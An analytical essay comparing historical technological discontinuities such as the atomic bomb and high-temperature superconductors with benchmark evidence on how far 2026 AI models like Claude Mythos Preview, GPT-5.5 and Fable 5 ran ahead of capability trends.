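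The bomb also shows a drawback of measuring jumps in years. Explosives had improved so slowly that eleven doublings equaled thousands of years of progress. At the seven-month doubling time of AI time horizons, eleven doublings would equal six and a half years of progress. An AI model could therefore make the same proportional leap as the atomic bomb and still fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. This supports some readers' objection that the study's method rules out most jumps in fast-moving fields. We can infer almost nothing from the 0.1% rate about jumps of a few months, which are what people argue about after an AI release.

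### The 1919 Atlantic flight

Until 1919 ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years. According to *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952*, the Mauretania set a record of 4.5 days in 1907. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts this jump at 351 years of progress, which implies liners had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year.

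Aeroplanes did not suddenly improve in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have beaten the ships' trend by about six years, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gained speed and range together over the next 16 years. When their range reached 1,600 miles, the Atlantic record jumped to include all the speed they had gained since 1903. The airspeed record has no discontinuity of ten years or more until 1956.

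A threshold of this kind can make a jump predictable. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Record aircraft crossings before 1957 were at a few hundred knots. The trend in Atlantic crossing speeds did not show that a jump was coming, but Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast one once rockets became fast enough.

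### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stayed below 30 kelvin. The leading theory seemed to rule out anything much higher.

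In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, which was 26 years ahead of trend according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The following year a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the discontinuity was 140 years. YBa2Cu3O7 also superconducts above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so it can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

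The record made a one-off jump and then kept rising faster than it had before. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old one. That average starts in 1986, so it includes the jump, but the record also rose about six kelvin a year after the jump, from 93 kelvin in 1987 to more than 130 in 1993.

Superconductors surprised physicists in 1986, a year before the big jump in their maximum operating temperature. The 1986 material was only modestly above the trend, but it was a ceramic and exceeded the supposed limit, and its discoverers won a Nobel Prize. By the time of the 1987 jump, physicists knew that the limit was wrong and were already searching similar materials.

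### Penicillin

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. It soon became the standard treatment for syphilis, so AI Impacts looked for a jump in US syphilis cases and deaths, but found none. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest sudden change, in 1944, equaled only four years of earlier progress. The largest sudden drop in deaths equaled five years of earlier progress and came around 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin to treat ten people. AI Impacts found that odd and suspected it was missing something. A national campaign against syphilis, which began in 1938, may explain part of the drop.

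Penicillin's cure rate also had a precedent. The previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, and one review gives penicillin an early success rate of 85%. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. On those figures, the share of all patients cured rose from about 23% to about 85%.

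Penicillin may have caused a jump on such a measure. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* estimated that the drug could be worth at least thirty years of progress, if several assumptions hold, but nobody had the historical data to check. The study covers only syphilis, so it cannot show whether penicillin caused a jump in the treatment of other diseases.

### Whether hindsight can make anything look continuous

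Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, objected to this way of sorting history. He argued that with enough archives and variables to choose from, a researcher can almost always find something that rose smoothly, as coronavirus cases did, so the word "continuous" stops meaning much. Branwen thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other groups of people and for the way they made decisions. Large ships developed gradually in Europe, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

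Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. He had classed radar as a discontinuity even though it improved gradually over a series of versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. He said that if he had explained away some real jumps, the true share would be higher than his 12 in 50. He conceded that the objection might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its work on printing. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press, but AI Impacts' records were too sparse to show a clear jump.

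Sempere's reply works for his own list because he judged each technology as a whole. AI Impacts' findings depend more on the choice of measure, but it published both the measures on which nuclear weapons jumped and those on which they apparently did not, so readers can at least see how that choice affects the results.

The same argument came up in a debate between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance suddenly, and Paul Christiano, who expects it to advance gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that a commenter showed OpenAI's GPT models had roughly followed the existing trend on a standard test of predicting text. Branwen answered that nobody had been able to tell from this trend which abilities would appear at which score, and Yudkowsky agreed. Christiano replied that he would happily predict gradual progress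 on other measures, such as the money people pay for AI, and that critics who disliked his measures should propose their own.

Christiano is right that a claim of suddenness needs a measure. But a smooth measure gives warning only if people know in advance which level of it matters. Simple physics gave that level for missiles, 7,000 knots, but nobody knew the text-prediction score at which a model would become useful. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* still argues for looking for smooth measures, because they make it easier to forecast and avoid surprises.

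### Black swans

People often call sudden advances black swans, a term from the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb. His prologue to *The Black Swan* gives three conditions for one. The event lies outside normal expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it seem predictable. None of these conditions requires a break from a trend, so a black swan is not the same as a discontinuity. Penicillin is a decent candidate for a black swan because Alexander Fleming discovered it by accident in 1928 and it went on to change medicine, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the data.

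The 1919 flight does not meet the first condition. Before the war, the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for the first non-stop crossing, so its readers knew people were trying. The superconductors of 1986 and 1987 were a real surprise, but mostly to physicists, and they have had nothing like an extreme impact outside physics.

Nuclear weapons had an extreme impact, but whether they were a surprise depends on the observer. According to AI Impacts, even physicists did not generally think them possible a few years before the first bombs. That changed when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* finds that the United States tried to build one practically as soon as it realised that it could.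 By the summer of 1945 thousands of scientists and officials knew about the bomb, and so did the Soviet leadership, through its spies. For almost everyone else the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August came without warning.

Taleb accepts that whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. His example is a turkey whose keeper feeds it every day until shortly before Thanksgiving, when its slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. AI companies likewise know about their new models before anyone else does, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

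### The debates after 1945 and 1957

Scientists who knew about the atomic bomb started arguing about its consequences before the public had heard of it. In June 1945 seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War. The Franck Report predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years and that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. The group thought an unannounced attack on Japan would make such an agreement harder to reach, so it proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

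The public debate moved quickly after Hiroshima. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it rejected the plan's terms on inspection and the veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, in line with the Franck Report's warning and almost four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

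In August 1957 the Soviet R-7 rocket made the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile. Grace estimates that such missiles cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. The Soviet Union announced the test within days, but the news caused limited concern in the West. The public alarm came after the launch of Sputnik in October.

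On 4 October another R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which caused a much greater shock. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and was harmless, and both superpowers had announced plans for a satellite two years earlier. Sputnik does not appear in AI Impacts' list of jumps in altitude, where the 1957 entry is for pellets shot into space. But anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal, and the launch proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket.

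President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not worry him. But within a year the United States had created NASA, a new military research agency and a large programme of federal money for science education. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. American satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States.

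## How far Claude Mythos departed from the trend

Estimates of how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend range from under a month to seven months. Much of that spread arises because the estimates use different tests, comparison models and versions of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic measured Mythos with its own index, the AECI, and against its own earlier models. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, used only public scores and compared Mythos with models from all developers. In June, Epoch AI built a separate index for cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of measurements, has included an estimate for Mythos Preview since 8 May.

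| Source | Measure | Trend used | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slope ratio on the AECI | Anthropic's models | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anthropic | AECI score | Anthropic's models | 5.8 points above trend, about 5 months |
| Point Estimate | AECI score, read off Anthropic's chart | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 months ahead |
| Point Estimate | ECI score, estimated from public results | All developers | 1 to 2 months ahead |
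| Point Estimate | Cybersecurity benchmarks, pooled | All developers | 0.75 months ahead |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index | All developers | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| METR | Time horizon | No lead calculated | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

### General capability

Anthropic gave the figure of 5.8 points in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A straight line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

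The slope ratio depends heavily on which model is chosen as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. But the later line then covers only two models, announced nine weeks apart, and a line fits any two points exactly. The 4.3 ratio mostly reflects the size of the gain between them, so it is very weak evidence of a faster rate. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

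Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as "quite large". The upward bend remained when staff changed the data and the method, but its size varied a lot.

Anthropic's index also cannot show whether AI as a whole departed from its trend. Point Estimate therefore placed Mythos Preview on the public ECI, using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark scores Anthropic had reported. The model scored 160.4, one month ahead of the all-developer trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a doubtful coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the score to 161.5, or two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5. Converting Anthropic's own index scores to the public scale put the model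 1.6 months ahead.

Part of the difference between two months and five is that Anthropic had been behind. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Opus 4.6 was 1.8 months behind the all-developer trend when it was released in February. In the same data, Anthropic's models gained 13.9 points a year on the public index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later. Extending that line to 7 April gives 157.3, so the Point Estimate scores put Mythos Preview roughly 2.6 to 3.6 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Using Anthropic's trend instead of the all-developer trend therefore adds nearly two months. The remaining two or so come from Anthropic's mostly internal benchmarks and the details of its fit.

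People disagree about which trend to use. The writer Ramez Naam argued in April that Claude had simply gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, though Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's calculation was meaningful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepted the comparison with OpenAI but preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. Those models had underperformed on this index, he reasoned, and Mythos should share their weaknesses. If it stopped underperforming anyway, forecasters should expect more from Anthropic's later models. That is a good reason to use Anthropic's own trend to forecast its models. But whether a single release moved the frontier depends on the comparison with OpenAI's models, which Mythos led by a month or two.

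Even that lead may come from how the models were dated. Point Estimate used the announcement date for Mythos Preview, because the public could not yet use it, and the general release date for every other model.

Mythos Preview's largest lead on any single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is also its least believable. The benchmark has 500 real problems from software projects. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which Point Estimate put ten months ahead of trend. But in February, OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems and found that 59.4% of those had faulty tests or descriptions. At least 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6% at most. Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. It could have done so by luck, by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers in training. Anthropic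 maintained that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the model's gains on this family of benchmarks.

SWE-bench Pro's problems are less likely to appear in training data, and the lead on that benchmark was about three months. But Anthropic's memorisation detector gave a typical solution on Pro a 42% chance of being memorised, against 35% on SWE-bench Verified. Either the detector is unreliable or Pro is no less affected by memorisation than Verified.

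Gains elsewhere were ordinary. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search, up from the previous record of 46.4%. This was only 1.2 months ahead of trend because scores on the test were already rising fast. On a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 86.9%, below the 90.1% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

### The cybersecurity dispute

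The AECI covers many skills, but Anthropic's strongest claims were about cybersecurity. Its system card called Mythos Preview a step change in finding software flaws and building working attacks from them. Point Estimate collected the comparable results available in early May, fitted a trend to the best earlier scores on each benchmark, and combined the estimates. The median estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and even the 90th percentile was only 2.6 months ahead. By the same method, GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was 1.36 months ahead.

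One result shows why the headlines and this estimate differed so much. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so finishing first was a smaller advance than it sounds. GPT-5.5 also cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so it might do better on an equal budget.

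A month later, Epoch AI reached a very different conclusion. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of it (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI first explains that testers had different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had an early checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one on 7 April, which Epoch AI calls the "April" version. Confusingly, the UK institute's April results were for the early checkpoint, and it published results for the stronger one in May. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so those who called the two models equal were right about the version they had seen. Only the stronger version had completed the simulated attack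 on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI could not count this result in its index because the institute had not published an average score for the attack.

Saturated benchmarks also hid the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws that models have to reproduce, it scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate considered this near-tie its best evidence against a large jump. But Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks had descriptions too vague to solve as intended, and suspected that the real ceiling was lower still. If so, the near-tie shows only that both models were close to the ceiling. Two newer benchmarks with more headroom, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the two models clearly.

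Epoch AI's estimate is better because it uses harder tests and the version that Anthropic gave to its partners. It is still imprecise, since most of the lead comes from four groups of tests and the intervals for the two models overlap. GPT-5.5 was also above the old trend, and it came out sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. Two companies exceeding the same trend within weeks suggests that the whole field had sped up, in which case not all of the seven months can be attributed to Mythos.

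The dispute also mixed two skills, and the evidence of a gain is clearer for one of them, building attacks from known flaws. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 managed this for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. On a formal version of the test, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 trials are less independent than they look, but it kept its lead when Anthropic removed both flaws. On another benchmark, from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the simulated attacks, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8, which was released seven weeks later.

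Epoch AI had no public benchmark for finding security flaws that was hard enough to measure further progress, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and an older model with a large budget might have produced a similar surge. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

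The best test of the model against earlier tools came from curl, widely used and heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked to a "particular higher or more advanced degree" than the others. But curl is only one project, and a hard case because it had already been searched thoroughly. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better by severity. That saves people a lot of checking, but nobody has shown how many more flaws the model finds for the same money.

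### METR's estimate

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos for a limited time in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's estimate is too imprecise to show how large the jump was. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's doubling time for recent models, 130.8 days, the trend would have reached about 17 hours by 7 April, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be on trend. Epoch AI roughly equated five ECI points with one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index. By that conversion, a model 5.8 points above the ECI trend should have a horizon a little more than twice what the trend predicts,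 or about 37 hours. METR's interval includes both 17 and 37 hours.

Some readers had expected far more. On the day of the announcement, a commenter in the thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* on the online forum LessWrong described "a huge discontinuous jump". Another participant's conversion of SWE-bench Verified scores implied a time horizon 5.7 times as long as that of Opus 4.6, and the commenter calculated that this meant a doubling every 24 days. The implied horizon was about 68 hours, above the top of METR's interval, but it relied on the benchmark with the faulty problems. The participant who made the conversion never published it, because nobody knew the highest fair score on that benchmark.

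According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, such conversions also greatly overstate the length of the tasks that models complete in real research. Naam compared extrapolations of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, and found that the gap between predicted and actual task length widened between June and October 2026.

### Whether the jump lasted

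The next test came in April with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic put one point above the line it had drawn through its models before Mythos, or less than a month ahead. Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller Opus class and scored below Mythos Preview, so its result shows that progress in the Opus models had not sped up, but doesn't show how the next Mythos model would perform.

The public index covers a longer period. The table compares scores from Epoch AI's September data with its all-developer trend, which rises by about 14.2 points a year. That data has no score for Mythos Preview, so the model's row uses the two Point Estimate figures.

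| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Trend that day | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 157.1 | −1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 160.4 to 161.5 | 159.5 | +0.7 to +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.4 |
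| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −1.8 |

Each score has an error of about three points either way, so none of these models is clearly off the trend line except perhaps Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are below it. GPT-5.5 Pro matched or passed Mythos Preview's estimated score sixteen days later. Fable 5 set the record in June but was only two weeks ahead of trend, although Anthropic considered its underlying model at least comparable to Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had scored as high as Fable 5 on 7 April, it would have been 2.5 months ahead, and most of that lead would have disappeared in the two months before the public release.

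No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5 on the index. By 1 September the trend had risen to 165.2, which left the record more than two months behind the trend. If Mythos had started a lasting increase in the rate of progress, new records would have kept pulling further ahead of the old trend. One summer is a short period, but the evidence up to then points to a small one-off jump in general capability, which the old trend soon overtook.

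Epoch AI's September analysis ends before the autumn releases, but its trend line extends to January 2027. To be on trend, a model had to score about 165.5 in early September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was new, about 167.4 in late October, when Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, and 167.9 on 9 November, when Fable 5.2 came out. A model five months ahead of the trend in November would have needed about 174, roughly the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected the next record to fall. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models in its title as the highest scorers on the ECI in November, so the summer pause had ended.

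On other indices, the lead has moved between several companies. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports similar scores. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, which was 13.6 points above Fable 5.1 but only 4.4 above GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon stayed ahead of it on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Fable 5.2 had a much larger lead on the simulated-robot test, where it scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. It also beat most AI systems built specifically to control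 robots, but that benchmark has too little history to establish a trend, so the lead can't be expressed as months ahead of one.

METR's newest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially in November, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. Nothing in the article suggests that a single 2026 model broke the curve. METR's public list has no estimates for some of the models that would best show whether one did, such as GPT-5.5.

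Cybersecurity capabilities kept improving quickly. On ExploitBench, one of the two benchmarks that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, two months later, 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which saturates the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. Epoch AI treats 65% as the practical maximum on that benchmark because many of the listed flaws cannot lead to a full attack, so the model got about two-thirds of what was attainable. Two companies made large gains within half a year, which fits a faster rate of progress in cybersecurity better than a single jump by Mythos.

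### A larger departure on a narrower measure

The biggest lead over a forecast in 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's, on a skill that most indices leave out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can complete without first writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). It puts Astra's limit between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

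The same researchers had earlier fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026. They expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the best estimate is right, Astra arrived about three years early. Even at the lowest figure in the range, it arrived more than a year early.

The range is so wide because the task suite was close to saturation. As with explosives, the gain amounts to years partly because the old trend was slow. Going from 7 to 30 minutes takes about two doublings, which the forecast spread over two years or more, but which take less than nine months at the pace of METR's ordinary time horizons. Astra's gain may still matter a great deal to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but it represents much less general progress than "three years" suggests.

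### Ten years and seven months

None of these results comes near the ten-year cut-off that AI Impacts used for technologies, so Mythos Preview was not a discontinuity by that standard. The seven months for cybersecurity are about 6% of the cut-off, and even the top of Epoch AI's interval is about 11%.

But as the comparison with the atomic bomb showed, hardly any jump could reach the ten-year cut-off in a field that moves this fast. At 14.2 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 142 points, nearly four times what the frontier gained between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Fable 5 in June 2026. On time horizons, it would take about 28 doublings. A model that far ahead in April 2026 would have had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes one person two million working years.

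A smaller lead can matter if it takes a model past an important threshold. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was mostly continuous progress, noting that scores on benchmarks like Cybench had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. To warn against poorly chosen benchmarks, he imagined an AI whose IQ rises by one point a year from 100. On a test made up only of tasks that require an IQ of 120, it scores zero for two decades and then suddenly gets everything right. Mowshowitz replied that sometimes the tasks above the threshold are the ones that matter, and then the effect is sudden even if the underlying ability rose smoothly. He thought Mythos Preview was such a case. Hardly anyone cares whether a model succeeds at an attack twice in several hundred tries, but a model that succeeds reliably changes how fast people have to fix their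 software.

A few months can also make a large difference to ordinary work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The trial was small and covered only one task. Fable 5 was on trend.

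## What could make one generation jump

Outsiders can measure how far a model is above its trend, but can rarely tell why. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview's gains to specific advances by its human researchers. It gave outside reviewers some details of these advances but did not make them public. A jump could come from a much larger training run, a new training method, a threshold that steady progress crosses, AI that speeds up AI research, or a missing insight about intelligence. These causes should affect later models differently. A company that spends far more than usual on one model should get a one-off jump, while a better method or a faster pace of research should change the rate of progress.

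### A much larger training run

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and weights. A developer can still cause a jump by scaling up far more than usual in a single step. Suppose developers normally train each year's model with four times as much computing power as the last, and capability rises by the same amount each time. A developer that uses sixteen times as much makes two years of progress in one, so its model is a year ahead of trend.

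AI Impacts doubts that adding hardware often causes a jump. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, leaving little room for a sudden leap. AI Impacts thinks a jump would require a sudden opportunity to use more hardware.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic found such an opportunity with Mythos Preview. In his view, the model fits the trend given its size and the time since the previous release, and the break was that Anthropic worked out how to get real benefit from a model that large. That could be the human research advance that Anthropic will not describe, but the company has not confirmed it.

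OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows why the benefit was in doubt. It was the company's largest model when it came out in February 2025. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 137.6 on the ECI, about four months ahead of the trend for models without reasoning training. But the company's o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, scored five points higher.

Later Claude models give the size explanation mixed support. Opus 4.7, from the smaller Opus class, stayed close to Anthropic's old trend in April, as expected if size caused the jump. But in July Opus 5, from the same class, came within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. Anthropic may have closed the gap by training Opus 5 on a larger model's answers, as developers often do with smaller models. The larger size put Anthropic only about three and a half months ahead of its own smaller models.

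Google itself named scale as a cause of Gemini 4 Argon's gains. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts the model at 53 on the company's index when Google announced it on 30 September, level with GPT-6 Astra. That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash class. The two were more than seven months apart, so much of the gain was overdue. CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but dropped it after spending roughly $400 million on training, by analysts' estimates. Argon's gain over Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much more recent model, was 12 points.

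Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared Argon with the trend in an internal index built from 92 tests. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 after, or 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, and Google attributed this to more investment and computing power.

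Google and Anthropic both have some reason to prefer explanations of this kind, because their safety frameworks treat AI-driven acceleration as a danger. Google's explanation also assumes that Argon's scores reflect its real ability. CzechCrunch relays doubts among Google employees, who found the model weaker at real coding than its results suggested, particularly at designing user interfaces. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said he had complete confidence in the team. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model a substantial advance for Google but said it did not persuade him to switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Argon was a jump for Google, bringing it level with the frontier, much as Mythos Preview took Anthropic from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead.

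### A new training method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach them to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Developers could now make models more capable in two new ways, by using more computing power for this training and by using more to let the finished model think for longer.

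These are the models behind Epoch AI's rate of about 14 points a year on the ECI, against about 6 for models without reasoning training. The two groups overlapped for five months, until February 2025, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the date. While ordinary models continued at their old pace, reasoning models pulled away from them:

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend of non-reasoning models | Months ahead of that trend |
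|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 |

By this measure, o1 was much further ahead of the existing trend than Mythos Preview, which was one or two months ahead of the frontier's trend. At today's rate of 14 points a year, though, o1's 8.4-point lead would equal only about seven months of progress.

Nobody could have been sure of the break on the first day, because the 90% interval for o1-mini ran from 133.0 to 138.0, and its lower end was barely above the old trend. o1, released three months later, was the first model whose whole interval was far above it. The break was both a jump and a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's two trend lines are already 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out, and the gap grows after that.

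The new method did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and it scored 139.7, well above any ordinary model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March. A new method tends to speed up the whole field because rivals can copy it or have often been working on it already.

It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from the method itself. The program Ho and colleagues used dated the change in rate to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its line for non-reasoning models ends there. Nobody can check how fast the older approach would have improved with 2026 budgets.

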